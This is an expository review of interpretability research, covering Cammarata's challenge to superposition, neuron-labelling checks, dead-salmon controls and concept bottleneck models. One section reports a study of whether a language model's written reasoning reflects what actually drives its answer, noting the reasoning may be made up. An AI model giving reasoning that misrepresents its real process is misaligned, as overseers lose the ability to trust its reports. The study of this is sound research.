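In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made neuron 4e:55 famous, withdrew the usual interpretation of it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly, without first training an SAE.

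*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55. The older technique generated an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in these images whatever the neuron detected. The team made the generated images activate the neuron in the way real photographs do, and also looked at what suppresses it most. On this evidence, the neuron detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

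The second classic case was a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had published it in 2020 as an example of a network storing cars in the spare capacity of dog neurons. When the team traced signals through the circuit and cut connections, they found that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, and send their signal to both the car and the dog classes. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network reads out the combination of neurons that supposedly stored the car feature, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

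In a third experiment, the team tried to force superposition by cutting an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were legible but broader than before, and a single "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. SAE features responded to a range several times as wide as the original neurons did.

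Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect, during training, things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

This is serious evidence about two famous examples, but it has limits. "V shape" is a loose description that fits many images. It is more credible because round shapes suppress the neuron, and correct predictions on new photographs would make it more credible still. The retraining experiment is a weak test of superposition because the theory predicts superposition for rare features, and curves appear in almost every photograph. Curves are also closely related to one another, so merging them is the natural way to save space.

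Cammarata reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a version of InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Researchers had once found almost no such neurons in that layer. The original architecture still produces messy late layers when retrained, although Cammarata found that even its least legible neurons were growing into neighbouring territory. The result shows that a network of this size can be legible and that the mess was avoidable, but not that the original network was easy to interpret.

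Recursive generalization also solves only part of the problem of explaining a network. 高 gives the example of a neuron that at first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers and eventually responds to broccoli as well. Even if every step in between makes sense, someone told only that this neuron was active can't tell which of the two was in the input.

### What the replies add

In transformers, the design behind most language models, layers that move information between words alternate with blocks called MLPs. The neurons discussed here are the units inside the MLPs. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with public weights, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and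 says the numbers depend on what counts as "one thing".

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. A neuron may still contribute unrelated concepts at different times, but in the cases sampled, it contributed two at once about 1% of the time or less.

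The sharpest criticism concerns sparsity. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This model divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some experts for each word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the test left out one expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

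inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models need per token, a word or part of a word, to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and the largest model, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A neuron isn't harder to understand because many others are active, so this doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons are legible. It does mean that a complete explanation of one word in a large model would run to hundreds of thousands of items.

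Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A transformer has a residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors expects something like superposition there, where more compression is needed, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If so, SAEs may still be needed for the residual stream, where researchers often apply them.

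The replies all concern language models. The new reading of InceptionV1 still rests on the work of Cammarata's team.

### Giving a unit a name

Every claim that a neuron or feature is interpretable depends on how people labelled it and checked the label. The oldest labelling method is for a person to look at the images or texts that activate the unit most and write down what they have in common. This is slow, and the strongest examples can be misleading because the unit may also respond moderately to other things.

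Vision-language models removed the need for both the person and the outlined regions. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2022, runs a large set of unlabelled images through the network and records how strongly a neuron responds to each. A vision-language model scores how well each candidate phrase fits each image. CLIP-Dissect then labels the neuron with the phrase whose scores most closely track its responses. The candidates can come from any list of words, including concepts that no one has outlined in images.

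In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to explain the neurons in language models. One model read text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote an explanation of the neuron. Another model read only the explanation and guessed the neuron's activation on each word of other text. Explanations scored higher when the guesses were closer to the real activations. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

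Research agents, language models that run experiments by themselves, have since replaced this single pass over examples. Tigges and colleagues had agents describe neurons and then checked the descriptions in three ways:

| Check | What another model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Decides whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate | Estimates the activation token by token, to stand in for the neuron after it has been switched off | Repairs 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
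| Trigger | Writes new text meant to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

The first check sounds the most impressive but is probably the easiest to pass. Passages that activate a Colorado neuron are easy to tell apart from random text, most of which has nothing to do with the American West. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. High accuracy can also still mean many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the description is right 95% of the time both for passages where it fires and for passages where it doesn't, the description will produce about 50 false alarms for each real firing. The simulation is more informative because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model gets from the neuron, though the 73% applies only where the neuron is strongly active. The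 third check matters because a description based on a few coincidences in the examples would be unlikely to produce record activations in new text.

A label can also accurately describe what activates a unit but leave out the unit's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" to the output, both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only what activates it, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

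### Making the prediction pass through the concepts

An SAE trained on a finished network leaves part of the activations unexplained, and the network may be using that part. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid this problem by inserting an SAE between two layers and sending only its reconstruction onwards, so that every class score depends entirely on the discovered concepts. Researchers have also built concept bottlenecks on SAE features, but the network that computes the concepts in those models usually stays opaque.

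To make the rest traceable, *FaCT* uses B-cos layers, which have no constant terms and no ReLU. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A B-cos unit multiplies that sum by a power of the cosine between its weights and the input, so it responds strongly only when the two point in a similar direction. For any given image, the whole stack of layers then works as one weighted sum, with weights that depend on the image. The score for class $k$ is exactly

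$$g_k = \sum_j \tilde{w}_{kj}(u)\, u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ and the sum also runs over positions in the image. In one example, the concept "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The same reasoning applies in the other direction, so each concept's strength is an exact sum of contributions from pixels, and the resulting heat map needs no estimation.

Even though the contributions add up exactly, a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. The weights $\tilde{w}_{kj}(u)$ depend on all the concept strengths, so removing "yellow" would also change the other concepts' contributions, and the score could fall by more or less than 4.3%. Measuring a concept's effect still requires removing it and running the network again.

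Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also needed to check that a discovered concept stays the same across images. Comparing it with outlined parts, as Network Dissection does, fails for concepts nobody outlined, such as the mast of a ship or the white stripe on a dog's face. Their C²-score uses DINOv2, a separate vision model, to describe the region where the concept appears in each image. The score is the average similarity between these descriptions over pairs of images, with more weight given to images where the concept is strong, minus the same value for a concept placed at random. Their concepts scored higher than those of earlier methods, and the network's accuracy stayed competitive on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

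In a user study, participants also found these concepts more interpretable than those from earlier methods. But finding a concept interpretable is easier than using it to predict what the network will do. The C²-score has a similar limit because it uses DINOv2 to measure whether the regions look alike, and DINOv2 may group images differently from people.

### Concepts behind written reasoning

Language models can explain themselves by writing out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is easy to read, but it may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used SAEs to compare the two. They had five open models answer questions from four datasets twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning, and kept only the questions where the two answers agreed. They then used the same SAE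 on both runs to list the concepts active when the model answered.

Many concepts were active in both runs. To find out whether these mattered, Wang and colleagues subtracted them from the activations in the direct run and measured how far the probability of the model's answer $\hat{y}$ fell:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid a) - P\Big(\hat{y} \,\Big|\, a - \sum_{i \in S} u_i v_i\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of shared concepts. The amount of overlap barely predicted the size of this drop. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median drop, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Two runs can therefore share most of their concepts without those concepts driving the answer. Some concepts that did drive the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

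Overall, though, removing the shared concepts lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen other concepts, which had almost no effect. The drop was nearly as large as when the same number of the strongest concepts were removed. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the written reasoning draws on the concepts behind the direct answer. But they measured the concepts in both runs at the point where the model is about to give the same answer, so some of the shared concepts may simply encode that answer. Removing those would lower the answer's probability even if the written reasoning were made up.

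### Concepts in untrained networks

All of these methods can produce convincing results when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested a huge number of locations without allowing for some to pass by chance.

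*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same kind of result for the language model BERT with random weights. The model had never learned anything, so it couldn't recognise whether a film review was positive. But when the researchers ran 300 sentences from reviews through it and tested many features of its activations, a number of them correlated significantly with the reviews' sentiment. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and the correction wouldn't remove that result. Earlier work had also found apparently interpretable SAE features in untrained transformers.

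Even a network with random weights passes on much of the information in its input. Reviews that share words produce similar activations whatever the weights are, and so do photographs that share colours and textures. A clustering algorithm or a sparse autoencoder can pick up these similarities, and a person or a language model can give them sensible names. The resulting concepts are real properties of the data, but they aren't evidence of anything the network learned.

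To rule this out, the researcher compares the trained network with copies whose weights are random. The researcher runs the entire procedure on each copy, including the naming and the checks, and calculates the same score, such as the share of units whose names predict their activations on new inputs. If none of 99 random copies scores as high as the trained network, the probability of such a result by chance is at most 1 in 100. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a test of this kind eliminated some false discoveries from trained classifiers and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. A comparison with random text, like the one behind the 95% figure for neuron descriptions, is not a substitute because it changes the text but not the network.

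Other controls are narrower. Randomising only one block of layers shows whether that block contributes to the finding, and a partly trained copy shows when the concept appeared. A random rotation of the activation space, which Bau and colleagues used in 2017, tests whether single neurons are better units than other directions. Even when a finding passes all of these controls, other explanations may fit equally well, because large networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour alone, and different methods may find different ones.

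## How can a network be built to decide through named concepts?

Researchers can train a network to predict chosen concepts and then decide from them, instead of searching a finished network for concepts. Computer-vision researchers did this for faces and animals as early as 2009, but networks that learned to predict answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks and found that it reduced accuracy only slightly on the two tasks they tried.

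In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a function $h$ turns an input $x$ into concept scores, and a function $g$ turns those scores into the answer, $g(h(x))$. For a knee X-ray, $h$ might give scores for "bone spur" and "narrowed joint space", and $g$ would grade the arthritis from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues build a CBM by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept. Every training example needs labels for all the concepts as well as the correct answer, but the finished model needs only the image.

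A soft bottleneck passes each concept to $g$ as a score between 0 and 1, while a hard bottleneck passes only yes or no.

### Three ways to train it

Joint training adjusts both functions at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(g(h(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(h_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer for example $i$, and $L_C$ measures the error in concept $j$. $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors count. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer can represent anything that helps it predict the answer. If $\lambda$ is very large, training prioritizes getting the concepts right.

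Sequential training fits $h$ to the concept labels, freezes it, and then trains $g$ on $h$'s scores. Independent training trains $g$ on the true concept labels instead, so $g$ receives $h$'s scores only when the model is in use.

The choice affects how $g$ handles $h$'s mistakes. If $h$ is bad at recognising bone spurs, sequential training teaches $g$ to give spurs less weight. Independent training shows $g$ only correct concepts, so $g$ copes less well with $h$'s mistakes but works better when a person corrects them. Joint training also lets the answer influence how $h$ scores the concepts. This can raise accuracy, but the scores may then encode information that isn't part of the concepts' meaning, a problem known as leakage.

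### Birds and knees

For their first task, Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The labels came from crowdworkers who were not bird experts and sometimes disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish brown, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes.

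The second task used 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The model had to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing.

| Model | Birds: species wrong | Knees: typical error in severity (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
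| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the knee X-ray task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. This task favours the bottleneck because radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. On the bird task, joint training reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the other two methods reduced it by more than six.

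The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong. A linear classifier fitted to the ordinary network's activations, as for a CAV, got 9% wrong. That is barely better than always answering "absent", which would be wrong about 10% of the time because only about one attribute in ten is present on average. On the F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "absent" answers, the bottleneck models reached 0.92 and the linear classifier 0.77.

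Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against the same kind of background, and in testing they shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network then got 62.7% of the species wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share an attribute such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with one. The bottleneck model's high error rate means that the backgrounds still affected it strongly.

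### Correcting a concept

The main attraction of a bottleneck is that a person can change a concept's value and let the model recompute its answer, which is called an intervention. Suppose that $g$ is a simple sum, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

$$\text{severity} = 0.2 + 0.9 \times \text{spur} + 0.6 \times \text{narrowing}$$

For one X-ray, $h$ gives 0.8 for spur and 0.5 for narrowing, so the severity is 0.2 + 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.22. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets the spur score to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.50.

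The same calculation explains the original answer, since 0.72 of the 1.22 came from the spur. It shows how the model reached its prediction, not what caused the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help a model predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's score for swelling can improve the prediction even if reducing the swelling would not affect the disease.

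To measure the benefit, they simulated a perfect expert by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the data. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected randomly chosen groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

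The independent models benefited most, as their training would suggest. A joint knee model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, because its concept scores no longer matched them well. Corrections also helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network they used for $g$ on knees with a linear function, although accuracy beforehand was similar, and they could not explain why. A model's accuracy on concepts and answers is therefore not enough to predict how much corrections will help.

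These simulations are optimistic because the expert never makes a mistake, so they don't replace studies with real people. On birds, the expert's answers also come from the typical attributes of the species, although Koh and colleagues left out corrections to parts that the photograph doesn't show.

### When the concepts leave something out

If two species differ only in a mark that isn't on the concept list, a strict bottleneck can't tell them apart. Adding unlabelled units beside the concepts restores the accuracy, but $g$ can then rely on those units, and correcting the concepts has little effect.

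Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, instead gave each concept more room. Their model computes two vectors for every concept, $c_i^+$ for when it is present and $c_i^-$ for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the probability $p_i$ that it is present:

$$\hat{c}_i = p_i\, c_i^+ + (1 - p_i)\, c_i^-$$

A person who knows that the concept is present can set $p_i$ to 1, and $g$ then receives only $c_i^+$. Training replaces $p_i$ with the true value a quarter of the time so that $g$ learns to respond to corrections. In a test on face photographs with 256 classes and only six labelled concepts, this model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

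The evidence on corrections is mixed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that their concept embedding models gained more from corrections than ordinary bottleneck models did. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) corrected the bird attributes one at a time, starting with those the model was least sure about, and averaged the accuracy over all the steps. Concept embeddings averaged 87.5% and a hard bottleneck 96.0%, even though the embedding model was more accurate before any correction (69.6% versus 67.3%).

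The two results come from correcting concepts in different orders, and perhaps from training the models differently. But embeddings might also respond less to corrections because they contain information beyond the named concept. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings", birds of the same species lay close together, so the vectors contain information about the species as well as the wings. This extra information makes the model more accurate, and changing $p_i$ doesn't remove it. It may also be why these models withstand a few wrong corrections better than ordinary bottlenecks do.

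### When the network already exists

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) converts a trained network into a bottleneck model by fitting a concept activation vector (CAV) for each concept, using 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. These images can come from a different dataset than the one used for the original task. An input's score for each concept measures how far its activations lie along that concept's CAV. A linear function with few non-zero weights then makes the prediction from these scores, and only this function needs training on the original task.

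The result depends on whether the concepts suit the task. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 everyday categories, using 170 general concepts reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%. For skin lesions, eight medical concepts were nearly enough to match the original network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how often the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one, and this fell only from 96.3% to 94.7%. On lesions from a different collection, it fell from 82.1% to 73.6%. This second drop is a clear loss, though they describe both results as matching the original network.

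Their hybrid version adds a second path, $r$, directly from the activations $a$ to the answer:

$$\text{score} = g(\text{concepts}) + r(a)$$

Adding the residual path $r$ brought accuracy on CIFAR-100 back up to 68.0%. Training $r$ last and leaving $g$ unchanged keeps the concepts' contributions as they were. But 16 percentage points of the accuracy come from a path that nobody can interpret, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) counts such residual paths as a loss of faithfulness to the bottleneck.

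Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, allow corrections without any bottleneck. They train a probe $q$, which predicts the concepts from the activations $a$ at one layer, on a small labelled set. When a doctor supplies the correct concepts $c'$, a search finds new activations $a'$ that minimise

$$\lambda\, L_C\big(q(a'),\, c'\big) + d(a, a')$$

The first term makes the probe's predictions from the new activations match the doctor's correction, and the second keeps the activations close to the originals. The rest of the network then computes a new answer from $a'$. Laguna and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to respond better to such edits, and on chest X-rays these networks gained more from corrections than concept bottleneck models did. The network can still use information unrelated to the concepts, so this method lets a doctor correct the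 model but does not fully explain its answers.

### When nobody has labelled the concepts

Few datasets come with concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) replaced the people who choose and label concepts with two other models. They asked the first, the language model GPT-3, to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted any phrase that was too long, nearly the same as another, or so close to a class name that it would give away the answer.

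CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, scored how well each remaining phrase fitted each training image. Oikarinen and colleagues then trained the concept layer so that each unit's responses followed the scores for one phrase, and dropped the phrases that the layer couldn't learn. Finally, they fitted a linear function with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the resulting network had 4,505 concepts and was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. On photographs of 365 kinds of places, its accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 48.6%.

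Such a model is limited by how well GPT-3 and CLIP cover the subject. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who also tried concepts from CLIP, warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised signs such as the "blue-whitish veil" of some melanomas. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that the concepts language models generated for skin lesions often included things no photograph could show, such as "warm to the touch".

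### When the concepts depend on one another

In the knee example, removing the spur left the score for narrowing at 0.5. But spurs and narrowing tend to occur together, so learning that there is no spur should also make narrowing less likely. An ordinary bottleneck doesn't make this adjustment, so the radiologist has to correct every related concept separately.

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed an autoregressive bottleneck, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order, each from the image and the concepts before it. Correcting one concept easily updates the later ones, but updating the earlier ones takes repeated sampling. Predicting concepts one at a time is also slow when there are many.

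Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid the fixed order. Their model works with logits, which are scores that run from minus to plus infinity and convert to probabilities, with 0 meaning 50%. It predicts an average $\mu$ for each concept's logit and a covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the logits vary together. When a person corrects concept 1, so that its logit becomes $\eta_1'$, the average for concept 2 becomes

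$$\mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{21}}{\Sigma_{11}}\,(\eta_1' - \mu_1)$$

Their example is a yellow warbler whose main colour the model fails to recognise as yellow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the logits for "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" each have a mean of −1, a probability of about 27%, and that the ratio $\Sigma_{21}/\Sigma_{11}$ is 0.8. If the correction moves the first logit to 2, the second rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to 1.4, or about 80%, so the crown colour doesn't need a separate correction.

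The person says only that the bird is yellow, so the model has to choose the value 2 itself. Vandenhirtz and colleagues pick the logit that best fits the person's answer without being too far from the original prediction. Park objects that this is a shortcut and can change the other concepts too much when the model was very unsure about the corrected one. On CIFAR-10, the stochastic model's accuracy dropped after the first few corrections.

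Park's own model uses latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts that it learns without labels. One of them turned out to contain uniformly black birds from several species, including blackbirds, a crow and a cowbird. The model treats concepts as independent within a latent class, so all the dependence comes from not knowing which class applies. If a person reveals some concepts, and $L_k$ is the probability of those answers in class $k$, the weight $\pi_k$ of the class changes by Bayes' rule:

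$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l L_l}$$

Classes that fit the answers gain weight, and the predictions for the remaining concepts follow from the new weights without any search or sampling.

Park compared these models on the bird data. Before any correction, the hard bottleneck identified 67.3% of the birds, the autoregressive one 69.2%, the stochastic one 69.9% and the latent-class one 72.4%. After five corrections, accuracy was 76.8% for the hard bottleneck, 87.5% for the stochastic one and 96.9% for the latent-class one.

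The bird data exaggerate this benefit because all birds of a species have the same labels. A model that learns which attributes go together has largely learned each species' profile, so a few true answers can narrow the choice to one species. On CIFAR-100, where CLIP labelled each image separately, the latent-class model averaged 51.0% over all the correction steps, compared with 45.2% for the hard bottleneck.

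### Concepts taken from the network itself

A language model can propose concepts that the network can't recognise. To avoid this, De Santis and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of an ordinary network. For each direction the autoencoder finds, they give GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, ten images that activate the direction strongly and ten that don't, and it proposes a name. GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 images per concept by whether the named concept is present. The researchers use these labels to train a new concept layer and a linear function on top of it.

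The method trains the new model's bottleneck on GPT-4.1's concept labels instead of using the SAE's activations directly, because a name is only a guess about what an SAE direction represents. The SAE is used only to find candidate concepts. The new model approximates the original network, but its explanations apply to its own decisions rather than the original's. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet.

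To keep explanations short, De Santis and colleagues limited the models so that an average of five concepts made up 95% of the total contribution to a class score. Under this limit, their model reached 72.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the original network and 62.2% for a label-free bottleneck. On skin lesions, it reached 72.8%, compared with 79.4% for the original network and 61.4% for the label-free bottleneck. A concept that the network already distinguishes is probably easier to learn than one that a language model proposes without seeing the data. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies a similar method to CLIP's image encoder and uses a multimodal language model to summarise the images that score highest for each SAE direction.

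### Bottlenecks for text

The models described so far choose from a fixed list of classes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds two bottlenecks to CLIP, one for images and one for text, that score the same concepts. The model compares an image with a phrase by multiplying their scores for each concept and adding up the largest products. A user can therefore type in a new class or search for images by description, and the products show which concepts produced the match. In one case, the model wrongly answered "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture showed no such sign. Setting that concept's score to zero corrected the answer.

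GPT-3.5 proposes the concepts for each dataset, and an object detector labels the images. With five concepts per decision, the model averaged 71.1% on four datasets. The 23.28% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the average of four earlier models, the best of which reached 68.6%. For classes the model hasn't trained on, Shi and colleagues use a general list of 15,000 concepts. With this list, accuracy was 66.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for CLIP itself. On birds it was 36.3%, compared with 62.3% for CLIP, perhaps because a general list doesn't include the markings that distinguish similar species.

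They also simulated corrections by raising the scores of all concepts labelled as present, which increased accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7% to 87.1%. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell slightly, so the gain depends on which concepts they raised. But in the training images, the detector could label only concepts that GPT-3.5 had listed for the correct class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the corrections partly revealed the correct class, and someone who didn't already know it couldn't have made them.

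Most of these papers report results on the bird data. Their ordinary networks score between 61% and 85%, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Model | Who proposed the concepts | Who labelled them | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck, Koh and colleagues | The dataset's creators | Crowdworkers | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Post hoc, Yuksekgonul and colleagues | The dataset's creators | Crowdworkers | 58.8% | 61.2% |
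| Label-free, Oikarinen and colleagues | GPT-3 | CLIP | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| SAE features, five concepts, De Santis and colleagues | An SAE, with names from GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Multimodal, five concepts, Shi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | An object detector | 75.0% | 84.5% |

The label-free method's accuracy depends on using many concepts. When De Santis and colleagues limited the method to five concepts, it reached only 58.1% on the bird images.

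Researchers have also put bottlenecks into language models. Sun and colleagues introduced one such model, CB-LLM, in 2025, and Shi and colleagues borrow part of their method from it. CB-LLM scores how closely a text relates to a concept by using a language model to turn both into lists of numbers and taking their dot product. A restaurant review could get a score for "slow service" without anyone labelling it. But a review that praises the restaurant because "the service is never slow" is also closely related to "slow service", so it could get a high score too.

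## Does a concept in the model mean what its name says?

Suppose a bottleneck model has to distinguish two equally common bird species that both have white breasts. It gives "white breast" a score of 0.91 for every bird of the first species and 0.97 for every bird of the second. Both scores count as "present", so the model is right about the concept every time. But a threshold of 0.94 also separates the species perfectly, and training rewards the model for using it. The explanation "second species, because of the white breast" would describe the calculation accurately but mislead a birdwatcher, who knows that the first species has a white breast too.

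Corrections can go wrong in the same way. If the birdwatcher confirms that a bird of the first species has a white breast and raises the score for that concept from 0.91 to 1, the model wrongly changes its answer to the second species. The extra information in the score is called leakage, and it can't be detected by measuring how accurate the concepts or the answers are.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $y$, measured in bits. For two equally common species it is 1 bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. The mutual information $I(c_i, y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing concept $i$ reduces that uncertainty. If $c_i$ is the true label for the concept and $\hat{c}_i$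 is the model's score, the leakage is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)\big)}{H(y)}$$

In the example, the true concept carries 0 bits about the species and the score carries 1, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. If the scores overlapped and the best threshold correctly classified only 90% of the birds in each species, the score would carry about half a bit. A second measure makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts, and is high if the scores for "white breast" and "black wings" are more closely related than their true labels are.

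One of their experiments shows that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model bases its answers on the concepts. They trained two soft bottleneck models on artificial pictures of three-dimensional shapes, and both reached 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the answers. The models differed only in $\lambda$, the weight of the concept errors in training, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. When they replaced the predicted scores with the true concepts, the first model still got every answer right, but the second model's accuracy fell to about 33% because its final step had learned to rely on something other than the concepts.

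If accuracy drops when true concepts replace the scores, that is therefore evidence of leakage, but finding no drop doesn't rule leakage out. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage measure and this drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The measure can also miss leakage because it compares total amounts of information. If a score loses some of its concept's real information about the answer and gains the same amount from elsewhere, the measured leakage is zero.

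### Where the extra information comes from

The most intuitive cause of leakage is a concept list that leaves out something the answer depends on. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. If the model detects any sign of spread in the image, training tends to make it encode that sign in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also changes the information about spread. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from complete lists, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

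Leakage also increases when the step from concepts to answer is too simple. Suppose a species has either a white breast or black wings, but never both. A weighted sum of two yes-or-no values can't express that rule, but a weighted sum of scores can if the score for "white breast" also depends on the colour of the wings. A linear final step therefore leads the model to distort its concepts whenever the true rule isn't linear, and leakage rose in 7 of 9 such comparisons. This is a drawback of linear functions, which researchers choose because they make the final step easy to check. But a linear function of the true concepts was almost perfectly accurate on the bird data and on a set of skin lesions, so the problem doesn't always arise.

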